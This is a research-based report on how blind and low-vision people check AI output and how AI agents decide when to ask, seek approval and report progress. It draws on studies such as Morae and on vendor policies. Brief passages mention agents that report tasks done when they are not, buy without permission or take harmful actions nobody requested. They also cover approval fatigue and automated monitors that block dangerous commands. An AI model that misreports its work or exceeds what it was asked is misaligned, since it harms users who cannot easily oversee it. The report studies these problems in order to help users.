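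Challenging an answer also reveals little about whether it's right. One participant interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues used Be My AI, an app that describes photographs and answers questions about them. It called the participant's white cane a hiking pole, even after the participant asked whether it was a cane. Another participant told the app that it had misread a phone number, and it apologised. Neither response is good evidence about the original answer, since a model can repeat a mistake or apologise for a correct answer.

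Nine of the 12 spreadsheet users checked the output with a different AI, especially for visual tasks. For a chart, they might use Be My AI or the screen reader's picture-description feature. A second AI can catch errors that only the first one makes, but a tool that works from a screenshot misses anything outside the visible part of the sheet. Different models also tend to fail in similar ways, and according to the A11y Paradise summary, their agreement sometimes gave participants false confidence. The more often two models make a shared error, meaning the same mistake for the same reason, the weaker their agreement is as evidence.

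Disagreement between tools is a useful warning, but the user may still be unable to find the right answer. A participant in the 2023 interviews photographed a room and got conflicting descriptions from two apps. One mentioned a clock and the other a hat, so the participant knew that at least one was wrong but couldn't tell which. Another participant wanted to check the order of the buttons on a grill and could tell that Be My AI had it wrong. A second app didn't help because it was designed to read text and the buttons had symbols.

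A sighted person is the most reliable check on visual results, and 11 of the 12 spreadsheet users said they would ask one. Users often don't know what to ask, but a sighted helper may notice a duplicated legend without being asked about legends. The helper could easily miss an average calculated from the wrong rows, because the number looks normal. A screen-reader user who inspects the formula is more likely to find that error.

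Sighted help takes time, sometimes costs money, and often means giving up some privacy. Most participants in the 2023 interviews used Be My Eyes, which connects them to volunteers, and many used Aira, a paid service with trained staff. They also checked small things with people who happened to be nearby. One asked drivers from a transport service what colour their shirt was, to see whether an app had been right. One participant limited the loss of privacy by asking their father where to point the camera at a utility bill, so that the app would read the amount due without revealing the account number.

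The remaining strategy is to compare the answer with what one already knows. This takes almost no effort and can work even when the user isn't trying to check anything, much as a sighted person may happen to notice the wrong city on the screen. One participant tried Be My AI in a familiar bar and heard it list brands that the bar didn't sell. The strategy fails when the wrong answer is plausible. The app Seeing AI told another participant to complete paperwork by October 1st. The "10/01" on the form meant January 10th, but nothing about the answer sounded wrong. More generally, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), who interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people for *More Than Just Access*, point out that people are best at catching errors on subjects they know, but often turn to an AI because they don't know the answer.

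### What has changed since 2023

Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 people in September and October 2023, when chatbots that could describe a picture were new. All 26 used Seeing AI, Microsoft's app for reading text and recognising objects, but only seven used Be My AI, which ran on GPT-4. Many of the errors they described were easy to spot. The software would read ".com" as "dot corn" or drop the first letter of "Cheetos", and experienced users corrected this without thinking about it. A language model's mistakes are more likely to appear in fluent sentences, as with the brands in the bar.

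Chatbots also let people ask the same AI again. One participant complained that with Seeing AI, you took a picture, got a description, and couldn't ask anything further. By 2026, follow-up questions were a standard part of checking. People also still use the older strategies. In *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people who ask an AI about pictures, participants cross-checked descriptions with other AI tools and used a cane to check whether an app had located something correctly.

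The hardest cases are still those described in *An Autoethnographic Case Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Utility for Accessibility* (2023), in which disabled researchers recorded their own use of AI tools and found that checking sometimes required the same help they had wanted from the AI. A researcher who needs a summary because the paper itself is hard to read can't easily check the summary against the paper, and a blind user can't easily check a description of a chart against the chart.

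Tang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 blind screen-reader users for *Everyday Uncertainty*, which lists errors, biases and constantly changing capabilities among the challenges. The last of these was probably less common with older apps. Participants in the 2023 interviews advised beginners to play with an app, preferably on things they already knew, and to find its strengths and weaknesses. That is good advice for a stable tool, but when a provider replaces an app's model without changing its interface, some of what the user has learned may no longer be true, and the user may not know anything has changed.

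### What decides whether people check

In *I look at it as the king of knowledge* (2024), Adnin and Das interviewed 19 blind people who used tools such as ChatGPT and Be My AI. They decided whether to check an answer based on the context, the stakes, how easily they could verify it, and how believable it was. Context can affect the other three factors, which correspond fairly well to the terms of the earlier formula. The stakes are the loss *L*, ease of verification covers both the cost *c* and the detection chance *d*, and believability is the user's estimate of the error rate *p*.

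Later studies mostly confirm that stakes matter. In *Say It My Way*, participants checked an AI less often when it read text than when it described or located things. But they wanted a sighted person or several AI tools to confirm its readings of medication labels, test dates and medical reports. Dey and colleagues' participants were happy to have an AI help with e-mails and presentations but preferred a person for financial and medical matters, even if it meant asking for help. This requires users to know in advance which tasks are important, and Dey and colleagues rightly question whether they can. For example, a form that looks routine may turn out to contain a deadline.

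How easily people can check an AI's answers affects what they use it for. Participants in the 2023 interviews avoided tasks where errors were likely and hard to detect, such as looking for stains on clothes or for something they had dropped. They expected errors in documents too, but still used the apps to read them because they could usually work out the right word from the context. Similarly, some participants in the OLLA diary study kept the agent away from banking.

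Believability is the least reliable of these guides. It helps people catch "dot corn" but won't help them notice the wrong deadline, and as models improve, the remaining errors will probably be believable ones. Sighted people also depend on it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait for something suspicious may not check output whose only errors are hard to spot.

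Some respondents also said they checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the AI. This is to be expected as errors become rarer, but a few survey answers don't show how common it is.

People's accounts of how they check may differ from what they do. *Vibe Visualizing* recorded only three attempts to verify data in 60 sessions. All 12 blind participants in the spreadsheet study checked their results, which suggests that blind users may be more careful than sighted novices. But the two groups had different tasks and experience, so blindness may not be the reason.

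A user who can't rely on plausibility needs some other estimate of *p*. Some participants in the 2023 interviews wanted the app to supply one. If it said that a reading was 80% accurate, for instance, they could decide to find a person to read the document. Others didn't want more to listen to, and one participant objected that an app has no access to the correct text, so any percentage would come from its own measurements. Such ratings could still be useful, since a developer could test whether readings rated at 80% are right about 80% of the time. But a user can't easily run that test, so they would have to decide whether to trust the rating on the same grounds as the reading itself.

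### Distrust and daily use

People who distrust AI tools often use them every day. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) used seven focus groups with 20 disabled people aged 18 to 85 to examine how trust, privacy and identity affect the use of AI. The participants had a wide range of disabilities, and only some were blind or had low vision, so the study is better evidence of a common attitude among disabled people than of how blind people check AI output.

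The position in the title is easy to defend, because a tool can be untrustworthy and still be better than the alternative. For a blind person with a letter to read, the alternative may be waiting for a relative to visit and read it. An app that misreads one letter in ten can be preferable, particularly if most of the letters are unimportant. Dey and colleagues' participants valued being able to ask family and friends for routine help less often, and some had matters they would rather not disclose to anyone they knew.

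Privacy is a second source of distrust, separate from accuracy. One of these participants had once been wary of photographing a card for an AI tool but now did so more often, still with some concern, because "convenience kind of wins". Checking can make this problem worse. Confirming a bank letter with a second AI sends it to two companies, and asking a volunteer shows it to a stranger. A user may therefore leave a reading unchecked because the loss of privacy would do more harm than an error.

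The spreadsheet study shows that scepticism alone doesn't find errors. Its participants were sceptical throughout but still missed around half of the visual mistakes, because the methods available to them were poor at detecting these. Warning such users that AI can be wrong tells them nothing new. When Kelley and colleagues showed sample notices to members of the general public, they also disliked general warnings about mistakes. They preferred advice to check the results, and some asked how to do that.

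Perera and colleagues also found that participants trusted tools more when the interface was accessible and the company had a good reputation. One participant acknowledged agreeing with a tool even when its data was wrong. An accessible interface is a good reason to choose a tool, because it makes both the work and the checking quicker, but it is poor evidence that the answers are right. Developers who improve labels and headings to help blind users could therefore also lead them to accept more wrong answers, unless the same improvements make those answers easier to check.

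### From descriptions to actions

Many of these habits depend on a description having no effect by itself. A user who doubts it can ignore it, take another photograph, start a new chat or try a different app, and loses only time. But if an agent buys the wrong thing, the purchase has already gone through by the time the user doubts it, and repeating the request may place a second order.

Checking with a second AI therefore has to work differently after a purchase than it does with a photograph. A second app can repeat the job with the same photograph, and the user can compare the answers, but a second agent should open the order page and read out what is there, without trying to buy anything. It is also better to tell the original agent to open the order and read the size, which at least makes it look again, than to ask "Did you order the ten-inch pan?", which it may answer from its record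 of the conversation. Correcting an agent also carries some risk. If the user tells a chatbot that it misread a number, the worst result is another wrong number, but an agent may respond to a complaint by placing a new order without cancelling the old one.

It is also harder to learn from harmless experiments with an agent. A user can test a description app on a familiar shirt, but a realistic test of an agent's purchasing involves buying something. As a partial substitute, the user can tell the agent to fill a cart and stop, or give it a document whose correct final state they already know. The user learns little from these tests about how the agent will handle other programs or the steps left out of the test.

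In other respects, an agent's work is easier to check than a description, because the user knows what they asked for. A user who requested a ticket for Friday can compare the ticket with the request, while someone told that a photograph shows a hat may have no idea what should be there. This comparison doesn't help with details the user left out of the request or with alternatives they never heard about.

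Actions also tend to leave records. A purchase produces an order number and usually an e-mail, a message appears in the sent folder, and a saved file has a name and a date. Most of these records are text, which a screen reader handles well, and they come from the shop or the program rather than the agent. A participant in the 2023 interviews checked the misread phone number in a similar way. They had asked Be My AI to read the extension number on their office phone so they could give it to their family. When they called the number, they reached the school counsellor instead, so they found the error without a second AI or a sighted person.

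Such a record can show that an order exists, and often its size, date and price. It won't show that a better option was available. Users also have to know where to look. If the agent ticked a box for a monthly subscription, the evidence may be on an account page that the user has no reason to open. The record is often no help with visual results, since a saved file proves only that the agent made a slide.

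Agents also make it harder to reserve careful checking for important tasks. Dey and colleagues' participants would let an AI draft an e-mail because they could read the draft before sending it. But if someone asks an agent to write to their landlord about the heating, the agent can take that as a request to send the e-mail as well as draft it, even though they would have wanted to check it first.

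## When should an agent stop and ask?

An agent that e-mails a user's landlord may need to ask the user two questions. If the user rents a flat from one person and a garage from another, the agent has to ask who should get the e-mail, which clarifies what the user wants. When the text is ready, it has to ask whether to send it. This second question is an approval request, which gives the user a last chance to stop a consequential action.

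Developers can decide in advance to require approval for actions such as paying, sending and deleting, because these are easy to name and work much the same way on every site. But they can't list every choice a user might care about, so the agent will ask about those choices only if it detects during the task that more than one option fits the request.

An approval request at the end of a task is a poor substitute for an earlier clarifying question. The safety instructions printed in *Morae* require the agent to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, but not before adding an item to a cart. An agent that follows them will pick one of two equally cheap packs of water without mentioning the other, and then ask only whether to buy it.

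### How Morae decides to pause

Morae, the agent described in the *Morae* paper, is designed to find these choices automatically. It extends TaxyAI, the browser extension used in the paper's field study, and runs on GPT-4o. Before each step, the model receives the user's command, a simplified version of the page's code, a screenshot and the list of actions so far. It then works through three stages.

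In the planning stage, the model classifies each of its next actions as either critical or non-critical. An action is critical if it applies something the user specified or reveals information the model needs to determine whether there is a choice. Critical actions are not always consequential. For example, sorting a list by price has no lasting effect, but it is critical if the user asked for the cheapest item.

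The model then writes questions about possible ambiguities and answers them itself. The prompt suggests looking for several equally valid options, details the user left out, defaults the page filled in, and words such as "best" that don't settle a tie. Each answer is "yes", "no", "unanswerable and proceed" or "not important and proceed". The indicator *A*(*i*) is 1 if any answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise. A second indicator, *I*(*i*), is 1 if the agent has collected enough details for the user to make an informed decision.

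Finally, a decision function determines what happens next:

| State at step *i* | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Critical actions remain | Carries them out |
| *A*(*i*) = 1 and *I*(*i*) = 0 | Gathers more details |
| *A*(*i*) = 1 and *I*(*i*) = 1 | Pauses and asks the user |
| *A*(*i*) = 0 | Continues with the plan |

The paper's example is the request "add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to my cart" on Target's website. Under these rules, the agent would proceed roughly as follows:

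1. It searches for sweetened sparkling water and gets a long list. Many products fit the request so far, but sorting by price is a critical action that it hasn't done yet, so it sorts the list instead of asking.
2. Three flavours now share the lowest price. The model asks itself whether several products fit the request and answers "yes", so *A*(*i*) = 1. If it hasn't yet found the customer ratings, *I*(*i*) = 0 and it looks for them.
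3. Once it has the flavours and ratings, *I*(*i*) = 1. It pauses, presents the three products and waits for the user to choose.
4. The user picks one, nothing else is unclear, and the agent adds it to the cart.

If the agent had asked at the start, the user would have had to listen to a long list of products, even though sorting would have ruled out most of them. If it had asked before it found the ratings, the user would have had little to base a choice on. The order of the steps therefore matters more to a screen-reader user than to someone who can skim the page.

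*A*(*i*) and *I*(*i*) are the model's answers to questions it generated, not measurements. The same model also chooses the actions, so one error can affect both: if it misreads one of the prices, it will not detect the tie and the rule will not make it pause. The rule also ignores how much a choice matters unless the model classifies a question as unimportant, so a single "yes" stops the agent whether the choice is between flavours or between flights.

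### Right pauses and needless ones

The researchers tested Morae on 256 tasks from the field study and ran each task three times. The agent was supposed to pause at a particular step in half of the tasks and finish the rest without asking anything. They counted a pause as correct only if it came at exactly the step they had marked. They had developed the method on a separate set of 54 ambiguous tasks, so Morae hadn't been tuned to the test cases.

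| | Morae | OpenAI Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of pauses that were correct) | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Recall (share of needed pauses that the agent did not miss) | 69.8% | 59.1% |
| Success where a pause was needed | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Success where no pause was needed | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| Overall success | 55.2% | 53.1% |

Telling a model to ask when it is unsure had little effect. One version of the agent was told, with three examples, to pause whenever the user's preference was unclear, and its recall was only 18.6%. Another version questioned itself at every step but didn't prioritize critical actions. Its recall was 57.9%, but its precision was only 32.6%, and versions like this reportedly often stopped too early.

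Morae's weakness was pausing to ask when it didn't need to. The published figures imply that it paused on about 38% of the tasks that required no pause, compared with about 22% for Operator. These unneeded pauses more than account for Morae's lower success rate on those tasks, because it failed without pausing on only about 17% of them, compared with 23% for Operator.

Morae's small overall lead also depends on the even split between tasks that need a pause and tasks that don't. Morae has the higher overall success rate only if more than 42% of tasks need a pause. In the field study, ambiguous requests made up 38% of the tasks that the agent reported complete, or 32% including the tasks it didn't finish, so Operator would have had a slightly higher success rate on that mix.

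That isn't a good reason to prefer Operator, because the test counts a needless question as a complete failure, just like a wrong purchase. In practice, the user would answer and the agent would continue. Failing to ask a necessary question is usually worse for a blind user, who may never find out about it.

### What ten users gained

Ten blind or low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and an up-to-date TaxyAI in two-hour remote sessions. The nine tasks, three each on Target, Google Calendar and Google Docs, included adding the highest-rated beer to the cart and putting page numbers in a document.

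| Average per participant | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched the participant's preference | 4.03 | 2.98 | 1.92 |
| Seconds per task | 129 | 87 | 56 |

The paper doesn't state the denominators. The completed tasks are probably out of nine for each agent, which would make the completion rates 61%, 43% and 29%. The preference figures can't be turned into percentages without knowing how many choices came up.

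Morae took about 50% longer than Operator on each task. But users completed more tasks with Morae, so its pauses may have added little time per completed task. If the times include failed attempts and the completion counts are out of nine, users spent about 212 seconds per completed task with Morae, 200 with Operator and 193 with TaxyAI.

Participants also ended up with more varied results when they used Morae. The entropy of their results, which is zero when everyone ends up with the same option, was 1.58 for Morae, 0.86 for Operator and 0.22 for TaxyAI. People evidently didn't all want the option an agent would have picked for them. But more variety doesn't prove that every question was worth asking, because someone asked to choose a flavour will name one even if they hardly care.

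All ten participants preferred Morae, but the researchers were testing their own system, and it differed from the other systems in more than its pauses. Participants couldn't inspect Operator's remote browser with their own screen readers, and TaxyAI lacked Morae's sounds and its forms for entering choices. The study is good evidence that Morae as a whole helped these ten people, but it doesn't establish how much of the benefit came from the pauses.

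The agents in the comparison are also out of date. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page, the company has closed the Operator website and withdrawn ChatGPT agent, which had taken over Operator's functions. Current models are more capable and should have fewer plain failures, but they don't necessarily ask more often.

### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent should ask when the expected loss from a wrong guess is greater than the cost of the interruption. The following version of that rule is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the studies. Let *g* be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong and *k* the cost of the question to the user. If the guess is wrong, the user notices in time with chance *n* and has to spend *R* on repairing it. Otherwise, they bear the full loss *W*. Asking pays when

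*g* × [*n* × *R* + (1 − *n*) × *W*] > *k*.

Suppose a question takes 30 seconds to hear and answer, a mistake noticed in time takes two minutes to fix, and an unnoticed mistake wastes half an hour.

| Chance of noticing the mistake (*n*) | Expected loss from a wrong guess | Ask if the chance of a wrong guess is above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 288 s | 10.4% |
| 50% | 960 s | 3.1% |
| 20% | 1,464 s | 2.0% |
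| 0% | 1,800 s | 1.7% |

A sighted user who glances at the cart might notice nine in ten of the agent's mistakes, while a blind user who doesn't have time to check everything might notice two in ten. If the agent has a 5% chance of guessing wrong, it should go ahead for the sighted user and ask the blind user. An agent that uses the same threshold for both will ask the sighted user too often or the blind user not often enough.

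Questions may also burden a blind user more, since they have to listen to the options one by one. That raises the threshold in proportion. But in this example, a question would have to burden the blind user about five times as much before the two thresholds were equal.

The difference disappears when nobody can reverse the action, because finding the mistake afterwards doesn't help. *R* then equals *W*, and the agent should ask everyone at the same threshold, 1.7% in this example. Blind users therefore need extra questions mainly about mistakes that are easy to fix but hard to notice, such as the wrong size in a cart or a meeting in the wrong calendar. Approval policies usually don't require approval for these steps because the user can still correct them.

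Whether the agent should ask about the sparkling water depends on the user. If it picks at random from three flavours at the same price, it will be wrong two times in three for someone who has a favourite. If getting the wrong flavour is as annoying as losing a minute, the expected loss is 40 seconds, so the 30-second question is just worthwhile. Someone who drinks any flavour loses nothing from a random pick, so the question only wastes their time.

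The agent must estimate *g* and *W* to apply the rule, and its estimates may be poor. One participant in the *Morae* study wanted the agent to state how confident it was in the options it suggested, to help them decide when to step in. That would be useful only if the agent's stated confidence were a reasonable guide to how often it is right.

### Do newer agents ask which one?

Tests from 2026 suggest that agents still ask too few clarifying questions, and often the wrong ones. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents with simulated users who had different habits and left some requirements unstated, mostly in tasks that asked for information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and every other model in 5% or less.

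The models asked 609 questions in total. Only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Questions about stated requirements make screen-reader users do extra work just to learn that the agent didn't use the information in the original request.

A relevant question can also do harm if the agent asks it too early. In one task, an agent asked which year the user meant. The simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and every attempt failed. Morae's indicator *I*(*i*) addresses this problem, because an agent that first looked up the available years could have offered 2024. The simulated users' answers were also partly responsible, since 78% of them added details that weren't in the task. Real users would probably be more consistent, though they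 can't know what a website contains either.

An agent may also succeed without having worked out what the user meant. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gives agents frames from a first-person camera and asks them to do things on websites, sometimes with a request that could refer to more than one item. It examined the successful runs on 28 such tasks to see whether the agent had enough information when it chose. A model called Terra succeeded on 23. In 20 of those, at least two interpretations were still open when it chose, while in one it had received a clarifying answer and in another it had found enough evidence by itself. At least two interpretations were also still open in 18 of Gemini's 21 successes and 17 of Doubao's 20.

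Terra failed only five of the 28 tasks, so at most about a fifth of its guesses were wrong, but that doesn't show it was right to guess. In the example above, the agent should ask a blind user whenever the chance of a wrong guess exceeds 2%, and even a sighted user when it exceeds about 10%. This risk isn't visible in a success rate, because a lucky guess and a well-founded choice lead to the same final state.

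Two other benchmarks suggest how much asking could help. In *AmbiBench* (2026), a phone agent that could not ask questions completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones. Such agents sometimes met some of the user's requirements by guessing, which inflated their partial scores. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise success by about 15 percentage points when the user's goal is incomplete or ambiguous, and by about 8 points when the missing information concerns the context. Clarification would do little about violated constraints, because an agent that changes the font to Arial but forgets the requested size already has the information it needs.

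Asking more is not enough, according to *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents on incomplete requests where the missing detail is sometimes in the user's history and sometimes available only from the user. An agent that has ordered lemon water for someone six times could reasonably order it again without asking. This could save blind users many interruptions, but the agent must keep a record of what they buy and do.

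Developers can train models to decide when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that, after training with its method, an agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask in 84.0% of all cases, vague or clear. Methods with similar asking rates differed considerably in how often they were right, so the number of questions alone is a poor measure. These figures come from a set of written instructions. It is harder for an agent to notice, while using a shopping site, that several products fit the request equally well.

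For now, users can add "check with me first" to a request. In *PersonaCUABench*, on tasks that involved an action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user had requested to review the action first, and in 16% when the user had told them to act. But most of those questions were requests for confirmation, so the added instruction won't necessarily get an agent to bring up the other flavours.

### What commercial agents ask permission for

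The main developers have put more work into approval requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports how well its models ask for confirmation when they operate a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of them, scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for other actions. GPT-5.2 had already scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.94. OpenAI doesn't describe the test cases or explain whether needless requests lower the score. If the scores are the share of required confirmations that the model requested, as they appear to be, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted about one payment confirmation in 50 on these tests. That is a much better record than any agent's on clarifying questions, but at that rate a user who buys something every week would probably encounter a missed confirmation within a year or two.

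As of autumn 2026, the developers' help pages differ on what needs approval. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* covers the remote browser in ChatGPT Work. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* cover agents that work in the user's own browser.

| Agent | Asks before | Leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
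| ChatGPT Work, cloud browser | Actions that are hard to reverse or create a financial, legal or account commitment, such as bookings and payments | Signing in, and the final step on some sites |
| Gemini in Chrome, auto browse | Starting a task, sending messages, changing data, submitting forms, scheduling events, opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data | In some cases, completing payments, accepting terms of service and creating accounts |
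| Claude in Chrome | Entering sensitive information, granting authorisations, changing permission settings | Purchases, creating accounts and permanent deletions, which Anthropic prohibits in every mode |

When a purchase reaches payment, ChatGPT asks for approval and then pays, Gemini may ask the user to take over, and Claude isn't allowed to pay. Of these policies, barring the agent from paying best prevents unwanted orders. But the checkout may be the least accessible part of a shop's website, and the user may have turned to an agent to avoid it.

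None of the three policies requires the agent to ask when several products fit a request. OpenAI mentions pausing when the agent needs information, and Google tells users to watch for clarifying questions, but the model decides when to ask. The policies do cover the more urgent problem, the step where a mistake becomes expensive, but they don't help much with mistakes that a sighted user would notice and correct before that step.

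According to OpenAI's system card, developers who build on OpenAI's models can write their own confirmation policy in addition to the company's rules for high-risk actions. A developer of an agent for blind users could require it to ask before adding a product to the cart if another product has the same price.

Google warns that Gemini may complete a purchase without permission or confirm that a task is done when it isn't, and tells users that monitoring the agent is the most important protection. Approval requests were supposed to reduce the need for this monitoring, which is difficult for blind users.

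### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve too many actions stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code, an agent for programmers, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

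That figure proves little on its own, since a careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. In each session, one request was replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

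None of the testers' own files were at risk, which may have made them careless. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% could partly reflect who reached the fiftieth request, because people who click quickly get there sooner. Even so, careful reading was probably uncommon, because nearly seven in eight let a clearly dangerous command through.

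Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second system reviews each action and blocks dangerous ones. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and missed only six that testers caught. In a sample of real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

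These are Anthropic's figures in support of its own product, and they are about coding. But the company has acted on them. It made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Many more users will then get fewer approval requests unless they change the setting.

This change is probably good for blind users when the steps are routine. A request takes longer to hear than to read, and anyone whose screen reader is interrupted by requests dozens of times an hour will eventually say "yes" automatically. Anthropic reports no results for screen-reader users, so we don't know whether they tire of requests sooner than the testers did, or listen to them more carefully than the testers read them.

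However, automatic review can't replace clarifying questions. Anthropic designed its check to stop actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Adding plain water instead of lemon is none of these, and neither is putting an appointment in the wrong calendar. A safety check should let both mistakes through, even though the user gets the wrong result.

Fewer, larger requests may hold people's attention better. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Part of the gap must exist because a plan contains more to disagree with and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes, but the gap still suggests that people read plans. Gemini in Chrome and the manual mode of Claude in Chrome also present a plan before they start. This is a convenient time for a blind user to object, since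 nothing has happened yet and the plan is ordinary text.

A plan can't include what the agent hasn't found out yet. A user might approve "add the cheapest sparkling water to the cart" before the agent discovers that three flavours tie for the lowest price. Approving several actions together is also risky, because anyone who finds the list slow to go through will be tempted to skip the review. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, for example, describes a list of tasks that users can review one at a time or accept with a single "Confirm all".

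### How many questions do users want?

Blind users disagree about when an agent should stop and ask. One participant in the *Morae* study was comfortable letting the agent proceed on its own, but thought other blind users might want more pauses because they find the agent harder to monitor. The participant suggested a setting for pauses. Participants in the OLLA diary study wanted the agent to ask them before doing anything important.

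People disagree about how often an agent should ask partly because they have different questions in mind. The same person may reasonably want an agent to choose a page-number style without asking but to check before every payment. *Morae* proposes replacing the simple choice between pausing and proceeding with a score for each step, which would be compared with a threshold learned from each user's behaviour. Payments would then trigger a pause more easily than scrolling.

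Learning the threshold from behaviour is risky for blind users, though. Participants in the field study were mostly unaware of the alternatives, and someone who never hears about them won't complain about the agent's choices, so the agent would learn that it can ask less. A setting that users choose themselves has a similar weakness, since they may ask for few interruptions because the agent's guesses seem fine. It would be safer to start with more questions and let users turn off particular kinds after they have heard the choices.

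For choices the user can still undo, the agent could also go ahead and then mention the alternative. It might say, "I added the plain one. Lemon costs the same." Suppose hearing this takes five seconds and raises a blind user's chance of noticing a wrong guess from 20% to 90%. With the other figures from the earlier example, mentioning the alternative is better than asking when the chance of a wrong guess is below about 9%, and better than saying nothing when it is above about 0.4%. Many small choices probably fall in that range, so users who dislike interruptions could avoid most of them and still hear what the agent decided. The agent would have to mention the alternative before the order goes through.

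## How can the user follow a running agent, approve a step and take over?

If the agent mentions that lemon costs the same, the user has to hear it before the order goes through. But they may be writing an e-mail in another window when the message arrives, with the screen reader halfway through a sentence. A sighted user can glance over and see a moving pointer, a half-filled form or an unanswered question, but a blind user has only what the agent sends to their speech or braille output, and may have trouble finding a message they missed.

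### Sounds and status messages

The four participants in the *Morae* field study wanted sounds or text while the agent worked, and an explicit confirmation at the end. They already had a written log of the agent's steps, but it seldom showed accurately whether a step had succeeded. *Morae* then developed an agent that clicks when it selects a button or link, makes a typing noise when it fills in a field, plays a prompting tone when it needs an answer, and plays a different tone when an action succeeds.

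Marking each action with a short sound, such as a click, leaves the screen reader free for other work. If an agent performs 40 actions in five minutes and a spoken description of each takes three seconds, the descriptions would take up two of the five minutes, and the user could hardly listen to anything else while they played. Forty clicks would take a few seconds. But a click sounds the same whether the agent has pressed "Add to cart" or "Delete", so the user still needs text to find out what the agent is doing.

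Ten blind or low-vision people rated how well each of three agents kept them informed, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Average rating | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the agent's actions | 6.2 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Awareness of the results | 6.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Confidence in using the agent alone | 6.6 | 5.5 | 2.2 |

One participant said that with Operator they were often unsure whether the changes they had asked for had taken effect. The study used ratings to measure how informed participants felt, but didn't test whether they could tell a successful step from a failed one. Morae's success tone depends on the agent's judgement that the action worked. The tasks also came from a set that averaged about five steps, so it is unclear how useful the sounds would be in a 50-step task.

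TaxyAI ran in the participants' own browser, where a screen reader could read the page. It still scored lower than Operator, which ran in a remote browser they couldn't read. TaxyAI also completed fewer tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a readable page doesn't seem to be enough if the agent gives little feedback about what it has done.

The most detailed evidence about status messages comes from programmers. *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studied 13 blind and three low-vision programmers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. (The final version appeared at the CHI conference in 2026 as *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era*.) Participants had about an hour for a set task and then used Copilot in their own work for two weeks. In agent mode, Copilot edits files by itself but waits for approval before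 running a command.

While Copilot worked, participants kept hearing "Working" and "Progress". When it needed approval, they heard "Action required: Run command in terminal", and then "Progress" again. One participant asked what the command was and whether they were supposed to run it now. Another pointed out that the messages were brief and anyone who missed one wouldn't know what had happened. The interviewers ended up telling participants the status whenever they asked, and one participant replied, "You are my accessibility feature."

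An agent that is waiting for the user should therefore stop announcing progress and keep its question somewhere the user can find it. Participants disagreed about how much else they wanted to hear. Two wanted to know what "Progress" referred to. Another complained that the word kept interrupting their reading, so they had to listen to the same sentence again. A fourth worked in other programs while Copilot was busy and wanted to hear from it only when they had to act.

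Chen and colleagues recommend a shortcut that gives the current status on demand, and a do-not-disturb mode that announces only requests for input. These would settle most of the disagreement, because people who want details could get them without everyone else having to hear them. Users also need time to learn the sounds. One participant kept mixing up Copilot's sounds for different kinds of code change, while another couldn't tell them apart at first but later preferred them to speech.

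Some agents give no audible sign of progress. In May 2026, Colazzo and Anzillotti (2026), in *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, watched one low-vision computer engineer use the voice mode of Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. Comet played a tone when it was ready to listen but gave no non-visual feedback while it worked. During one long delay, the participant knew it hadn't stopped because he could make out a coloured animation around the page and knew such systems can be slow. A single participant can't show how other people would cope, but a totally blind user would also have heard nothing and couldn't have seen the animation.

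### Sharing one keyboard focus

An agent running on the user's own computer moves the keyboard focus as it works, and keystrokes go to whichever element has the focus. If the agent opens a dialog while the user is answering an e-mail, the screen reader starts reading the dialog, and the next few letters the user types may end up there. If the focus is on a button, pressing the space bar between two words could activate it.

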